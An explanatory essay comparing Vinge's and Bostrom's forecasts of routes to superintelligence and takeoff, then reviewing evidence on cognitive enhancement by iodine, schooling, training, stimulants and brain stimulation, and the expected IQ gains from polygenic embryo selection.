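# Enhanced humans, brain implants and networked intelligence as forecast rivals to AI

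## What did Vinge in 1993 and Bostrom in 2014 expect?

A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Most people who write about superintelligence expect it to be a computer program. A smaller body of work covers ways humans could supply some or all of the intelligence. Medicine or genetics might improve the human brain. An implant might join a brain to a computer so closely that the two work as one mind. Better networks and institutions might let large groups solve problems that no member could solve alone. Forecasters have sometimes treated these proposals as rivals to artificial intelligence (AI) and sometimes as steps toward it.

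Two texts compared the proposals with AI. In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge named four routes to greater-than-human intelligence and predicted when it would arrive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom named and ranked five routes. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, given above, leaves open what the intellect consists of, so an enhanced person or a large organisation could in principle qualify. The definition excludes chess programs, however well they play, because their skill covers a single domain.

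The idea of using machines to raise human intelligence predates the work of both Vinge and Bostrom. The British cybernetician W. Ross Ashby wrote about an "intelligence amplifier" in 1956, and the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider called for a "man-computer symbiosis" in 1960. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart published a research programme for "augmenting human intellect".

### Vinge's four routes and his date

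Vinge presented his essay in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. The essay was about the "Singularity", his name for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and the old models of the future stop working. Vinge thought science might reach it in several ways. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users might "wake up" together as one superhuman entity. Interfaces between people and computers might become so intimate that users could reasonably be considered superhuman. Biology might provide ways to improve the natural human intellect.

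Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years already, so Vinge gave calendar dates: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." These dates apply whichever route leads to greater-than-human intelligence.

Vinge supported his date with a trend in computer hardware, which had improved at a remarkably steady rate for decades and on which AI, networks and interfaces all depended. He offered no comparable trend for biology. He also reported that most participants at an August 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker, accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching the raw power of the brain. Counted from 1992, that gives 2002 to 2032, nearly the same window as Vinge's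 own.

Vinge thought the Singularity might never come if the brain was far more powerful than most researchers believed, or if the philosophical arguments against machine minds were sound. In either case, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s. A minority at the workshop suspected that single neurons compute much more than was generally believed, which might leave the machines of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain. Vinge ruled out a deliberate halt, arguing that if the Singularity could happen, competition between states and firms would make it happen.

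The essay's most distinctive claim is that intelligence amplification (IA), Vinge's name for the networks and interfaces together, was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman ability than pure AI. He reasoned that humans already embody solutions to the hardest development problems, so adding to a person should be easier than working out what a person is and then building a machine that is all of that. For what he called conjectural precedent, he cited the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's speculation that life began as an adjunct to growing crystals and the biologist Lynn Margulis's case for mutualism as a driving force in evolution.

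Vinge's argument shows that an amplified human starts nearer the goal than a blank machine does, but it gives little indication of how hard each further step will be. A route with a head start can still lose if every later improvement on it takes more work. Vinge did not compare the two rates of improvement. He also expected advances in AI and IA to help each other, and said plainly that he was not asking anyone to neglect AI.

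Vinge counted any improvement in finding information or passing it on as intelligence amplification (IA), and he said most of the people advancing it did not recognise it as such. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get a perfect score on any written intelligence test. The projects he recommended included chess tournaments for human-computer teams, software that treats a working group as a "combination organism", and the Internet, where he saw the fastest progress.

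Vinge was more cautious about direct links to the brain than his reputation might suggest. He thought a link carrying 100 bits per second was feasible and would be very useful to stroke victims. A connection into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if researchers knew the fine structure of the visual system and could place a vast web of electrodes with great precision. He thought it would be far harder still to add a fast channel to the ones the brain already has. He therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the hardware, and he expected no success in the first years. He gave no dates for these research proposals, and his 2005–2030 window should not be read as a prediction about implants.

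### How his list changed

Vinge kept revising the routes. *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (Vinge, 2005), his notes for a conference talk, divided IA into two possible outcomes, one of interface research and one of bioscience, and added a new route, "fine-grained distributed systems". In *Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), an article for *IEEE Spectrum*, that route became the "Digital Gaia" scenario, in which a network of microprocessors embedded in everyday objects becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. The other four scenarios were AI, IA through interfaces, direct biomedical improvement of the brain, and an Internet scenario in which humanity and its networks and databases together form a superhuman being. According to Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum*, he thought any of the five could happen by 2030.

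Two years later, Vinge no longer listed biology as a separate route. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) kept the 2005–2030 window and named AI, IA, computer networks plus humanity, and Digital Gaia as the routes. He wrote that biological life has its virtues but "doesn't have legs" in this context. He saw a similar limit in networks, where the human side stops at a few billion people however good the connections are, while the machine side has much more room to grow.

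Vinge's case for IA had also shifted. In 1993 his main claim was that IA would be easier than AI. In the 2005 notes he valued it chiefly because it might let researchers keep up as events approached a runaway and keep some thought and control in the process, even if it slowed nothing down. He had never been sure that IA was safe. In 1993 he hoped to find clearly safer approaches but ended up worrying that amplified individuals would form a "rather sinister elite". He repeated the worry in the 2005 notes in the words of a friend, Mike Gannis, who argued that people carry millions of years of bloody evolutionary baggage that a machine designed from scratch might lack. In *Non-Singularity scenarios*, Brand also summarised a talk in which Vinge expected AIs to drive the transformation once they could educate themselves. The "much easier road" of 1993 was therefore not his settled ranking of IA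 and AI.

### Bostrom's five routes and his ranking

Bostrom's list resembles Vinge's but adds whole brain emulation, which means running a detailed computer copy of a scanned human brain. The other items on his list are AI, enhanced biological cognition, brain-computer interfaces (BCIs, devices that exchange signals between a brain and a computer), and networks and organisations.

Bostrom wrote that true superintelligence "might plausibly" be reached first through AI, and that even if emulation advanced swiftly, AI would still be fairly likely to arrive first. He did not claim to know how long AI would take. No blueprint for general intelligence existed, and he allowed that progress might look hopeless until someone found a single missing insight.

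Bostrom was more confident that biological enhancement would work. He considered cognitive enhancement clearly feasible, above all through genetic selection of embryos, and thought it could eventually yield "at least weak forms of superintelligence". But he expected it to take five to ten years to gather enough genetic data, ten more for large numbers of parents to adopt the practice, and another twenty to twenty-five for the children to grow up and start productive work. Those delays total 35 to 45 years, or until roughly 2049 to 2059 counting from 2014. He therefore thought genetic enhancement was unlikely to have a significant effect on society before the middle of the century.

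Vinge and Bostrom use "weak" differently. For Vinge, weak superhumanity was a mind of human type running very fast, and he doubted that speed alone would achieve much: a thousand years of a dog's thinking might never add up to one human insight. Bostrom reserved "strong superintelligence" for a system vastly more capable than all of present humanity combined, so his weak forms presumably lie between that level and the best individual humans of today. He thought a large population of people, each about as gifted as the most intelligent person in history, might qualify as a weak form without any single member being superintelligent, if it had the education and institutions to match.

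Bostrom expected networks and organisations to matter sooner than biology because they are always improving. He thought they might eventually produce a weak form of collective superintelligence, but would more likely play a supporting role, gradually raising humanity's ability to solve problems, though over a narrower range of problems than better brains would. He ranked BCIs last and thought them unlikely to produce superintelligence, because surgery is dangerous and healthy people can already use computers with their eyes and hands.

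That last verdict contradicts Vinge less than it seems to. The route Vinge considered easier relied mostly on workstations, group software and the Internet, not implants. Bostrom's doubts about BCIs concern implants, and Vinge had reservations about those too. They disagree about the other half of IA, networks and interfaces. Vinge thought in 1993 that these might well produce superhuman intelligence before AI did, while Bostrom expected them to help somebody build AI.

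Bostrom committed himself much more to the order in which the technologies would arrive than to dates, so no part of his ranking is as easy to prove wrong as Vinge's 25-year window. For machine intelligence, he relied on surveys of specialists. The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* reports one in which leading AI researchers gave even odds that by 2050 there would be human-level machine intelligence, meaning a system able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The article adds that it could come much sooner or very much later.

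### Do several routes make arrival more likely?

Bostrom concluded that having several possible routes to superintelligence makes it more likely that at least one will succeed, and that a blockage on one need not prevent superintelligence. Vinge had made the same argument in 2010, when he called the broad range of relevant projects one of the strongest reasons to expect the Singularity. He counted hundreds of thousands of serious researchers across his routes, many of them unaware that they were part of the enterprise.

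The strength of the argument depends on whether the routes can fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that four routes each have a 30 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 per cent, if their outcomes are independent, but only 30 per cent if they all succeed or fail together.

A participant in *SRG 4*, an online reading group on Bostrom's book, objected: "There aren't really many paths, and they are not independent." The participant thought that organisations could hardly become much more intelligent than they already were, that biological enhancement and BCIs also had limits, and that only digital minds had a realistic chance of going well beyond anything that now exists. Someone answered that a team of people with ever better narrow AI has no upper limit. The objector replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from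 the AI.

The exchange brings out a real weakness, which is that the routes are not all independent, and counting the same development twice adds nothing to the odds. Vinge himself had said that three of his four routes depended on hardware, so a lasting stall in computing would have damaged all three. Some of Bostrom's routes also overlap. He took up Vinge's idea that the Internet might wake up, replaced the spontaneous awakening with many years of deliberate engineering on search, data formats and software agents, and then conceded that the scenario had become a version of the AI route.

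But success on one route may also open another, and Bostrom relied on this at least as much as on the number of routes. Enhanced scientists would do all research faster, including research on machine intelligence. He argued that even if present-day humans could never build it, their enhanced descendants might. *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*, a set of diagrams of the book, shows this with arrows from biology and networks to AI and emulation, but it has none from BCIs. A commenter reasonably asked why, since an implant that made researchers cleverer ought to speed up their work on AI as much as a genetic change would.

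On balance, the argument still holds, but in a weaker form. Biology supports it most, because a genetic route could succeed even if chips stopped improving. Networks and interfaces support it less the more their intelligence comes from software. The argument concerns only whether superintelligence eventually arrives, not when it arrives or which route gets there first.

### Takeoff, optimization power and recalcitrance

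Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. Bostrom defined human level as that of an ordinary adult with the information sources and technical aids available in a developed country in 2014. He fixed the year so that later improvements in people would not change the standard. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

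Vinge had used a simpler division between a soft takeoff, which takes years, and a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious warning. In 2008 he described a possible hard takeoff in which a research group tries variations on its theory until one experiment works and transforms the world within hours. He based that possibility on the speed of computer worms and on an analogy with the rise of humans among the animals. Bostrom considered a slow takeoff improbable and expected any takeoff to be explosive, though he admitted that history offers no precedent for a change of that size at that speed. *Superintelligence 6*, a later post from the reading group, interprets the shape of the curve in his graph of the process as probably an example and not a prediction.

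To analyse the speed Bostrom introduced two terms. Optimization power is the design effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, weighted by quality, so that an hour from an expert counts for more than an hour from a beginner. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. The relation between them is

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance,

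or dI/dt = O/R for short.

In an invented example, a system starts at 100 on a scale of capability. Its developers supply 20 units of optimization power a year and its recalcitrance is 4, so it gains 20 ÷ 4 = 5 points a year and reaches 200 in 20 years. Doubling the effort or halving the recalcitrance would cut that to 10 years. If the system instead did its own design work, with effort proportional to its level (20 units at 100, 40 units at 200) and recalcitrance still at 4, it would grow by 5 per cent of its current level each year and double about every 14 years. It would go from 100 to 1,600 in about 55 years, compared with 300 years at a steady 5 points a year.

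Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. As the example shows, growth after the crossover is exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but exponential growth can still be slow. He thought the doubling time might shrink to seconds in some scenarios, where a program improves its own software at electronic speed.

Bostrom presented the equation only as a way of organising the question. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to a critic from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that he described his equations as "intended for illustration only" and treated intelligence as a single number only for simplicity. One of his sample curves reaches infinity after 18 months, but he noted beside it that the assumption of constant recalcitrance would fail as the system neared the physical limits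 of information processing, if not before. Nobody had measured either quantity for a real system approaching human level, so the equation alone could not show whether a takeoff would take hours or decades.

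## How far can drugs, schooling and brain stimulation raise intelligence?

Bostrom expected biological enhancement to come mainly from genetic selection, which would take decades to produce working adults. Better nutrition, schooling, mental training, drugs and electrical stimulation do not alter the genome, and researchers have measured how most of them affect test scores. Comparisons of the results need to account for what the tests measure.

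### What an IQ point measures

An intelligence quotient (IQ) compares a person's test score with those of a reference group, usually people of the same age. Test publishers set the group's average at 100 and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, at 15. About two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, and roughly one in 44 scores above 130. Because IQ shows a person's position relative to others rather than an amount of intelligence, someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. The scale has no meaning far above the best human scores, where there is nobody to compare with, so it cannot express how far a superintelligence would exceed people.

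Researchers usually report the effect of an intervention in standard deviations, and multiplying by 15 converts the figure to IQ points. A gain of 0.2 standard deviations equals 3 points and would move a person from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. The conversion is loose when the test is not an IQ test, since a gain of 0.2 standard deviations in remembering words from a list does not raise IQ by 3 points.

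A higher score may also reflect something narrower than higher intelligence. *Students' intelligence test results after six and sixteen months of irregular schooling* quotes the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's definition of intelligence as the ability to reason, plan, solve problems, think abstractly and learn from experience, as distinct from "test-taking smarts". People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and general ability is what the tests have in common. A student who practises the puzzles in an IQ test will score higher on it without necessarily improving at anything else. Evidence that general ability has risen would have to include lasting gains on varied tasks that the person never practised.

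### Iodine and schooling

The thyroid gland needs iodine to make hormones that the developing brain depends on. *Benefits of Docosahexaenoic Acid, Folic Acid, Vitamin D and Iodine* summarises a meta-analysis that pooled the results of 37 studies, covering 12,291 young people in China. Those from areas with enough iodine scored 12.45 IQ points higher than those from severely deficient areas who received no supplements. Iodine supplements during pregnancy raised the children's scores by 8.7 points.

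Some of the 12-point gap probably has causes other than iodine. *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under*, a 2013 review, points out that communities with different iodine levels may also differ in many other ways that affect children. The review originally estimated an effect of 6.9 to 10.2 points, with the top figure coming from two randomised trials. In *Correction*, Bougma, Aboud and colleagues (2014) cut the trial effect from 0.68 to 0.48 because they had failed to convert a standard error into a standard deviation. With the correction, all four study designs in the review give 7 to 8 points.

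The benefit of iodine is much less certain when the deficiency is milder. *Iodine status and supplementation in pregnancy* reports that trials in mildly to moderately deficient pregnant women were inconclusive, and that only two were similar enough to pool for effects on the children. In *Diet and the Developing Brain*, a 2026 review, three of four studies of deficient adolescents reported higher nonverbal IQ after treatment, but there was little sign of better memory or attention. Iodine has one of the largest known effects of any intervention, but it works by correcting a deficiency, so children who already get enough would not see the same gain.

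Schooling helps more widely. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob pooled 42 data sets with more than 600,000 participants and found a gain of about 1 to 5 IQ points for each additional year, according to *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease*. That paper also used genetic variants as a natural experiment and estimated a gain of 0.16 standard deviations, or 2.4 points, a year.

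The estimated gain from a year of schooling depends heavily on the stage of education and the method. Children born a few months apart, on either side of a school-entry date, differ by a full year of schooling, and comparing them showed a gain of 5.23 IQ points from starting a year earlier. An extra year of basic education gave 2.06 points. Norway provides one strong case of added basic education, because it raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas between 1955 and 1972. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that tests of more than 100,000 men entering military service there showed a gain of 3.7 points per year of school.

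The pooled estimate for a year of higher education was only 1.20 points, and even that is doubtful. It came from studies that compared people with similar earlier test scores but different amounts of later education. Because a single test measures ability with some error, those who went on to university may already have been more able than their earlier scores suggested. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, a 2024 paper, allowed for this error and found a smaller effect. The 5-point gain from an early school year is therefore no basis for expecting ten more years of university to add 50 points.

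It is also unclear how much of the gain is in general ability. Schools mainly teach knowledge and skills, which psychologists call crystallized abilities, as opposed to fluid abilities such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* says that schooling may also raise fluid abilities, because it makes demands on memory and reasoning, but that knowledge can improve test results by supplying better strategies and test-taking skills. Both kinds of gain are useful to the student, but only a rise in general ability would do much for the prospect of superhuman people.

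### The Flynn effect

Whole populations have made larger gains than any of these programmes produced. Average IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade during much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after James Flynn, the political scientist who documented it. Publishers reset the average to 100 with each new edition of a test, so the rise shows only when people take an old edition and score above 100.

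If the trend in IQ scores continued for a century, the average person would score 130 by present norms. Extending it back a century gives an average of 70, low enough to suggest an intellectual disability. People of that time ran farms, firms and governments, so the rise in scores cannot have been entirely a rise in general ability. The gains were also much larger on abstract puzzles, such as completing a pattern, than on vocabulary and arithmetic. A rise in general ability alone should have lifted all of these together. Flynn gave much of the credit to modern schooling and work, which taught people to classify things and reason about hypothetical cases.

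Better nutrition and health probably contributed to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. But a country can eliminate iodine deficiency only once, and it cannot keep adding years of childhood schooling. In Norway and Denmark, scores levelled off and then declined around the end of the century. The Flynn effect shows that poor conditions had been holding scores down. It gives no reason to expect people who already have good conditions to gain at the same rate.

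### Training the mind directly

Working memory is the capacity to hold information in mind briefly while using it. Reasoning depends on it, so psychologists hoped that exercising working memory would improve reasoning generally. In a typical exercise, the n-back task, a person watches a stream of letters and signals whenever a letter matches the one shown a set number of steps earlier.

Training improves working memory a little, as *Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* found by pooling earlier meta-analyses. Any wider benefit is hard to detect. *Can we enhance working memory?*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 33 comparisons with 2,729 participants, estimated the effect of cognitive training on fluid intelligence at 0.007 standard deviations, or a tenth of an IQ point, with a margin of error from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of about 1.8. Studies that found larger gains in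 working memory did not find significantly larger gains in fluid intelligence, which casts doubt on the idea that improving working memory raises fluid intelligence.

A newer analysis, *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), is slightly more favourable. It separated "span" training, in which people recall a list after a delay, from "updating" training such as n-back, in which the list keeps changing. Span training had no detectable effect (0.008 standard deviations) on untrained abilities outside working memory, including processing speed, mathematics, intelligence and school achievement, but updating training had a small and statistically significant effect (0.12).

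It is therefore slightly too strong to say that there is no transfer at all. The difference between the two kinds of training fell just short of statistical significance. Studies had to include a control group, but that group did not have to do an equally engaging task, so some of the 0.12 could come from trained participants expecting to do better. Even at face value, 0.12 corresponds to less than 2 IQ points.

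### Drugs and electrical stimulation

Healthy students and workers use two prescription drugs in particular to improve their performance: modafinil, a treatment for narcolepsy, and methylphenidate (Ritalin), a treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts, Jones and colleagues (2020) pooled 47 studies of these drugs and d-amphetamine in adults who were not short of sleep. Modafinil improved performance by 0.12 standard deviations overall and methylphenidate by 0.21, while d-amphetamine had no effect. Methylphenidate's largest effects were on recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42).

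These numbers come from single doses and short laboratory tasks, usually with participants in their twenties. Roberts and colleagues also left out 22 papers because they could not obtain the necessary statistics. They concluded that the evidence did not support users' belief that the drugs are effective enhancers.

These drugs look less effective on harder problems. In *Not so smart?*, Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023) tested them using the knapsack problem, in which a person chooses among items of different value and weight to pack the greatest value without exceeding a weight limit. Good solutions require a systematic search, because the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of items. Forty people aged 18 to 35 attended four sessions at least a week apart, taking methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine (also called d-amphetamine) or a placebo at each, in varying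 order. They attempted eight problems twice per session. Neither they nor the experimenters knew which pill they had taken.

Participants found the best solution about half the time, and the drugs did not significantly change that, but they slightly lowered the total value packed. On methylphenidate and dextroamphetamine, participants spent longer on each problem and moved more items in and out. The increases on modafinil were not statistically significant. On all three drugs, each move added less value on average. The drop was about as large as if the problem had become 1.5 steps harder on a difficulty scale from 0 to 4. Participants' first full knapsacks also had less in common with the best one, which suggests that they were choosing more at random.

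The averages don't show that people who gained more value per move than others on the placebo tended to gain less than others on each of the drugs, and vice versa. *Central nervous system stimulants in recreational and medical use*, a 2025 review, likewise notes that stimulants help most where baseline performance is low. A drug with that pattern narrows the gap between people without raising the highest level of ability, which is what matters for reaching superhuman ability.

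One trial with 40 people and fairly high single doses cannot settle how the drugs affect office work. But Bowman and colleagues also gave standard laboratory tests of memory and attention, and the drugs' effects on those tests did not predict their effects on the knapsack problems. The modest gains that Roberts and colleagues found may therefore be a poor guide to the drugs' effects on complex work. A 2025 experiment tested exam performance and found no improvement (*Methylphenidate (Ritalin) does not improve exam performance in an experimental setting*). Across 93 randomised trials in patients, Oliva, Prudente and colleagues (2025) found more adverse events on stimulants than on a placebo (*Safety of Stimulants Across Patient Populations*).

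Electrical stimulation has produced even clearer trade-offs. In transcranial direct current stimulation, electrodes on the scalp pass a weak current through the skull to make the brain tissue beneath more excitable. *The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Teresa Iuculano and Roi Cohen Kadosh on learning numerical material. Stimulating one area helped people learn the material but made their use of it less automatic. Stimulating another area made its use more automatic but slowed the learning. The experiment measured two narrow skills and provides no estimate in IQ points. (Implanted electrodes raise different questions, which come later.)

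### Why has evolution not done it already?

There may be a general reason these effects are so small. In their chapter *The Wisdom of Nature* (2008), Bostrom and his Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg ask why, if a simple change would make people better, they have not already evolved to be that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Evolution has produced brains far more complex than anything engineers can design, and doctors often fail even when they only try to repair the body. An easy improvement to a healthy brain therefore probably has a hidden drawback, unless someone can explain why it has not already evolved. The challenge does not apply to iodine supplements for deficient children, which only restore normal function.

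One of the three kinds of explanation Bostrom and Sandberg accept is that conditions have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or about 60 per cent in newborns. Supplying that energy was hard when food was scarce but is easy in a rich country today. Caesarean sections have partly removed the limit that the birth canal set on the size of a baby's head. Demands have changed too, since nobody needed to read until a few thousand years ago.

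Evolution may also have failed to produce an enhancement because it favours leaving more descendants, while people want other things. For example, people use contraception. Greater mathematical talent might also improve a person's life while reducing the number of their children. Bostrom and Sandberg say that someone proposing such a change should be able to name a plausible way it would reduce reproduction, and be willing to accept that. If nobody can think of one, the real drawback may be a medical side effect that nobody has noticed.

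The remaining possibility is that evolution could not make the change, or has not had time to. It cannot build silicon chips, for example, and it can get stuck when every small change lowers fitness, even if a large one would raise it. It is also slow. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1 per cent needs about 230,000 years to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it.

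Methylphenidate is a good test case. It slows the removal of dopamine, a chemical messenger, from the gaps between neurons. Evolution could surely have adjusted dopamine levels by other means, so changed demands explain the drug's benefits better than any inability of evolution to produce them. A hunter-gatherer had to notice predators at the edge of vision and had little use for hours of concentration on a page. In *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, an updated version of the chapter, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021) suggest that the drug increases focus but reduces relaxed, wandering thought that stays aware of its surroundings, a trade-off many office workers would accept.

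Methylphenidate therefore passes the challenge as an aid to concentration, and the pooled trials show a gain in sustained attention. Participants also kept at the knapsack problems for longer, as expected, but they searched less systematically. The argument gave no reason to expect that, and a loss of wandering attention does not obviously explain it. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that passing the challenge removes only one reason to expect failure. Stories about ancestral life are also easy to invent and hard to check, so a plausible answer to the challenge should count for much less than a trial.

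The argument is more useful as a guide to where larger gains might lie. Bostrom and Sandberg are most optimistic about hypothetical treatments that would moderately increase brain growth before birth, prolong it slightly in infancy or supply more mental energy, because food and obstetric care have reduced the drawbacks these changes once had. None of the drugs in these trials increases brain growth before birth or prolongs it in infancy. A treatment that did would have to begin at those stages, so it would affect research no sooner than the genetic selection Bostrom had in mind.

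## How much intelligence can one round of embryo selection add?

Bostrom rested most of his hopes for enhanced biology on embryo selection, the use of genetic predictions to choose which embryo to implant after in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Selection picks one of several children the same parents could have had anyway, without altering anyone's DNA, so a single round can at best deliver the most favourable result in a small batch. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, expected its impact over the next 50 years to be "significant (but likely not drastic)". Most of the disagreement about the size of the gain concerns how accurate the predictions are.

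### From egg collection to implantation

The woman takes hormones that make her ovaries ripen many eggs at once. Doctors collect the eggs, and a laboratory fertilises them and grows the embryos for several days. Technicians remove a few cells from each embryo and genotype them, which means reading their DNA at a very large number of positions. The clinic usually freezes the embryos while it waits for the results. Software uses the readings to predict each trait for each embryo. The parents choose an embryo, and the clinic transfers it to the womb. If no birth follows, they try their next choice.

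Clinics already used most of these steps to look for missing or extra chromosomes and for diseases caused by a single faulty gene. Intelligence, like height and the risk of many common diseases, depends on thousands of variants. *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, a 2024 review, explains that cheap whole-genome genotyping made it feasible to screen embryos for conditions of this kind too. The extra cost is modest for couples already having IVF. Gwern, a pseudonymous independent writer, put it at $1,500 plus $200 per embryo in 2016 in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis. A couple who would otherwise conceive naturally must also pay for the IVF, which averages more than $23,000 a cycle in the United States, according to Truthdig's *Pricey IVF Test May Be Selling False Hope*.

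### How a polygenic score works

A polygenic score predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many DNA variants. A variant is a difference between people at one place in the genome, often in a single chemical letter. Researchers estimate the effects in a genome-wide association study, which compares the DNA of a very large number of people with their test results. At each position, a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. The researchers calculate how much the average result changes with each extra copy. The score is then

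score = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₘxₘ,

where each x is the number of copies a person carries of one variant and each b is that variant's estimated effect.

Suppose a score used only three variants, with effects of +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1 IQ points per copy. An embryo with two copies of the first variant, one of the second and none of the third would score 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. A sibling with none of the first, one of the second and two of the third would score −0.2 + 0.2 = 0, so the score would predict an IQ 0.4 points higher for the first embryo. Real scores use far more variants. The American company Nucleus Genomics uses about seven million to predict intelligence, according to MeteoWeb's *Selezione genetica degli embrioni per quoziente intellettivo* (2026).

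Many of the variants in a score probably have no effect on the brain themselves. They are markers that lie close to a variant that does, and people usually inherit the two together. A marker works well enough for prediction as long as that remains true, but it would be useless to anyone who wanted to edit the gene responsible.

Researchers test a finished score on people who took no part in the original study. They usually measure its success by variance explained, or R², which is the share of the variation in a trait between people that the score accounts for. An R² of 0.16 means the score accounts for 16 per cent of the variance, while other genes, upbringing, chance and errors in measuring the trait account for the remaining 84 per cent.

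### Siblings and ancestry

Most studies test genetic scores on unrelated people, which makes the scores look more useful than they are to parents choosing among sibling embryos. Live Science's *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits* notes that people with similar ancestry tend to live in the same regions and share social and economic circumstances. A variant can therefore be more common among people with higher test results without causing those results. Parents also pass on advantages outside their DNA. If a variant makes parents more likely to read to their children, all the children benefit, including those who did not inherit it.

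Comparing siblings removes most of this distortion, because they have the same parents and chance decides which of the parents' variants each child inherits. King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict* describes how researchers there compared siblings in a group of twins they had followed from age 7 to 26. About half of the scores' power to predict cognitive and educational outcomes came from differences between families, according to a summary of the study, *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs for Intelligence*. Scores for height and body mass index lost less of their predictive power when siblings were compared.

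Scores also work less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the study's participants, who are mostly of European ancestry. A marker and the variant it stands for may be inherited together in one population but separately in another, and some variants are common in one place and rare elsewhere. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026), by researchers at the embryo-screening company Herasight, measured the loss in American children aged 9 and 10. The effect of the company's score was 89 per cent as large among Hispanic children as among children of European ancestry, 66 per cent as large among African American children and 59 per cent as large among East Asian American children, though the last figure is rough because that group had only 136 members. A family's expected gain from selection would shrink in about the same proportion.

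### The expected gain

The calculation starts with how widely predicted IQs vary. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so its variance is 225. A score that explains a share R² of that variance produces predictions with a variance of 225 × R² and a standard deviation of 15 × √R². At an R² of 0.16, predictions for unrelated people have a standard deviation of 6 points.

Embryos from the same parents differ less than unrelated people do. If parents pair up at random, about half of a population's genetic variance lies between families and half among children of the same parents. Predictions for a couple's embryos therefore have a standard deviation of 15 × √(R²/2), which is 4.2 IQ points at an R² of 0.16. This reduction is separate from the loss of accuracy between siblings and would apply even to a perfectly accurate genetic score.

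The remaining quantity is how far the best embryo stands above the average of its batch. Polygenic scores follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, because they are sums of many small effects. The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. For two draws the figure is 0.56 and for five it is 1.16. Multiplying the two quantities gives

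expected gain = (expected maximum of n standard normal draws) × 15 × √(R²/2).

With ten embryos and an R² of 0.05, the gain is 1.54 × 15 × √0.025, or about 3.7 IQ points. The table lists the gains for other cases, in IQ points above the average embryo.

| Embryos | R² = 0.05 | R² = 0.16 | R² = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 11.5 |

The gain grows with the square root of the variance a score explains, so a score has to explain four times as much variance to double the gain. Adding embryos also brings diminishing returns. At an R² of 0.16, going from two embryos to five adds 2.5 points, while going from five to ten adds only 1.6.

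The R² in the formula should include only effects that remain when siblings are compared. If a company reported 0.16 from tests on unrelated people and half of that came from differences between families, the correct input would be 0.08. The gain from ten embryos would then be 4.6 points instead of 6.5.

An R² of 0.5 is hypothetical. Gwern pooled earlier estimates and found that common genetic variants could explain at least 33 per cent of the variance in intelligence scores, or at least 44 per cent with better tests. He took 33 per cent as the limit for selection and calculated a maximum gain of about 9 points from choosing among ten embryos. The best polygenic score available in 2016 would have yielded about 3 points.

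### What IVF takes away

Ten embryos is a generous assumption, since the median in IVF is about five. The top-ranked embryo may also fail to survive freezing, fail to implant or end in a miscarriage, and the couple must then use a lower-ranked one.

If a couple ranks five embryos using a score with an R² of 0.19, the first has, on average, a predicted IQ 5.4 points above the batch mean. The second is 2.3 points above the mean, the third is at the mean, and the last two are 2.3 and 5.4 points below it. If each transfer has an even chance of leading to a birth, half of such couples will not have the child they ranked first. Among couples who have a child from such a batch, the expected gain is 3.0 points, little more than half of the 5.4 points the formula gives.

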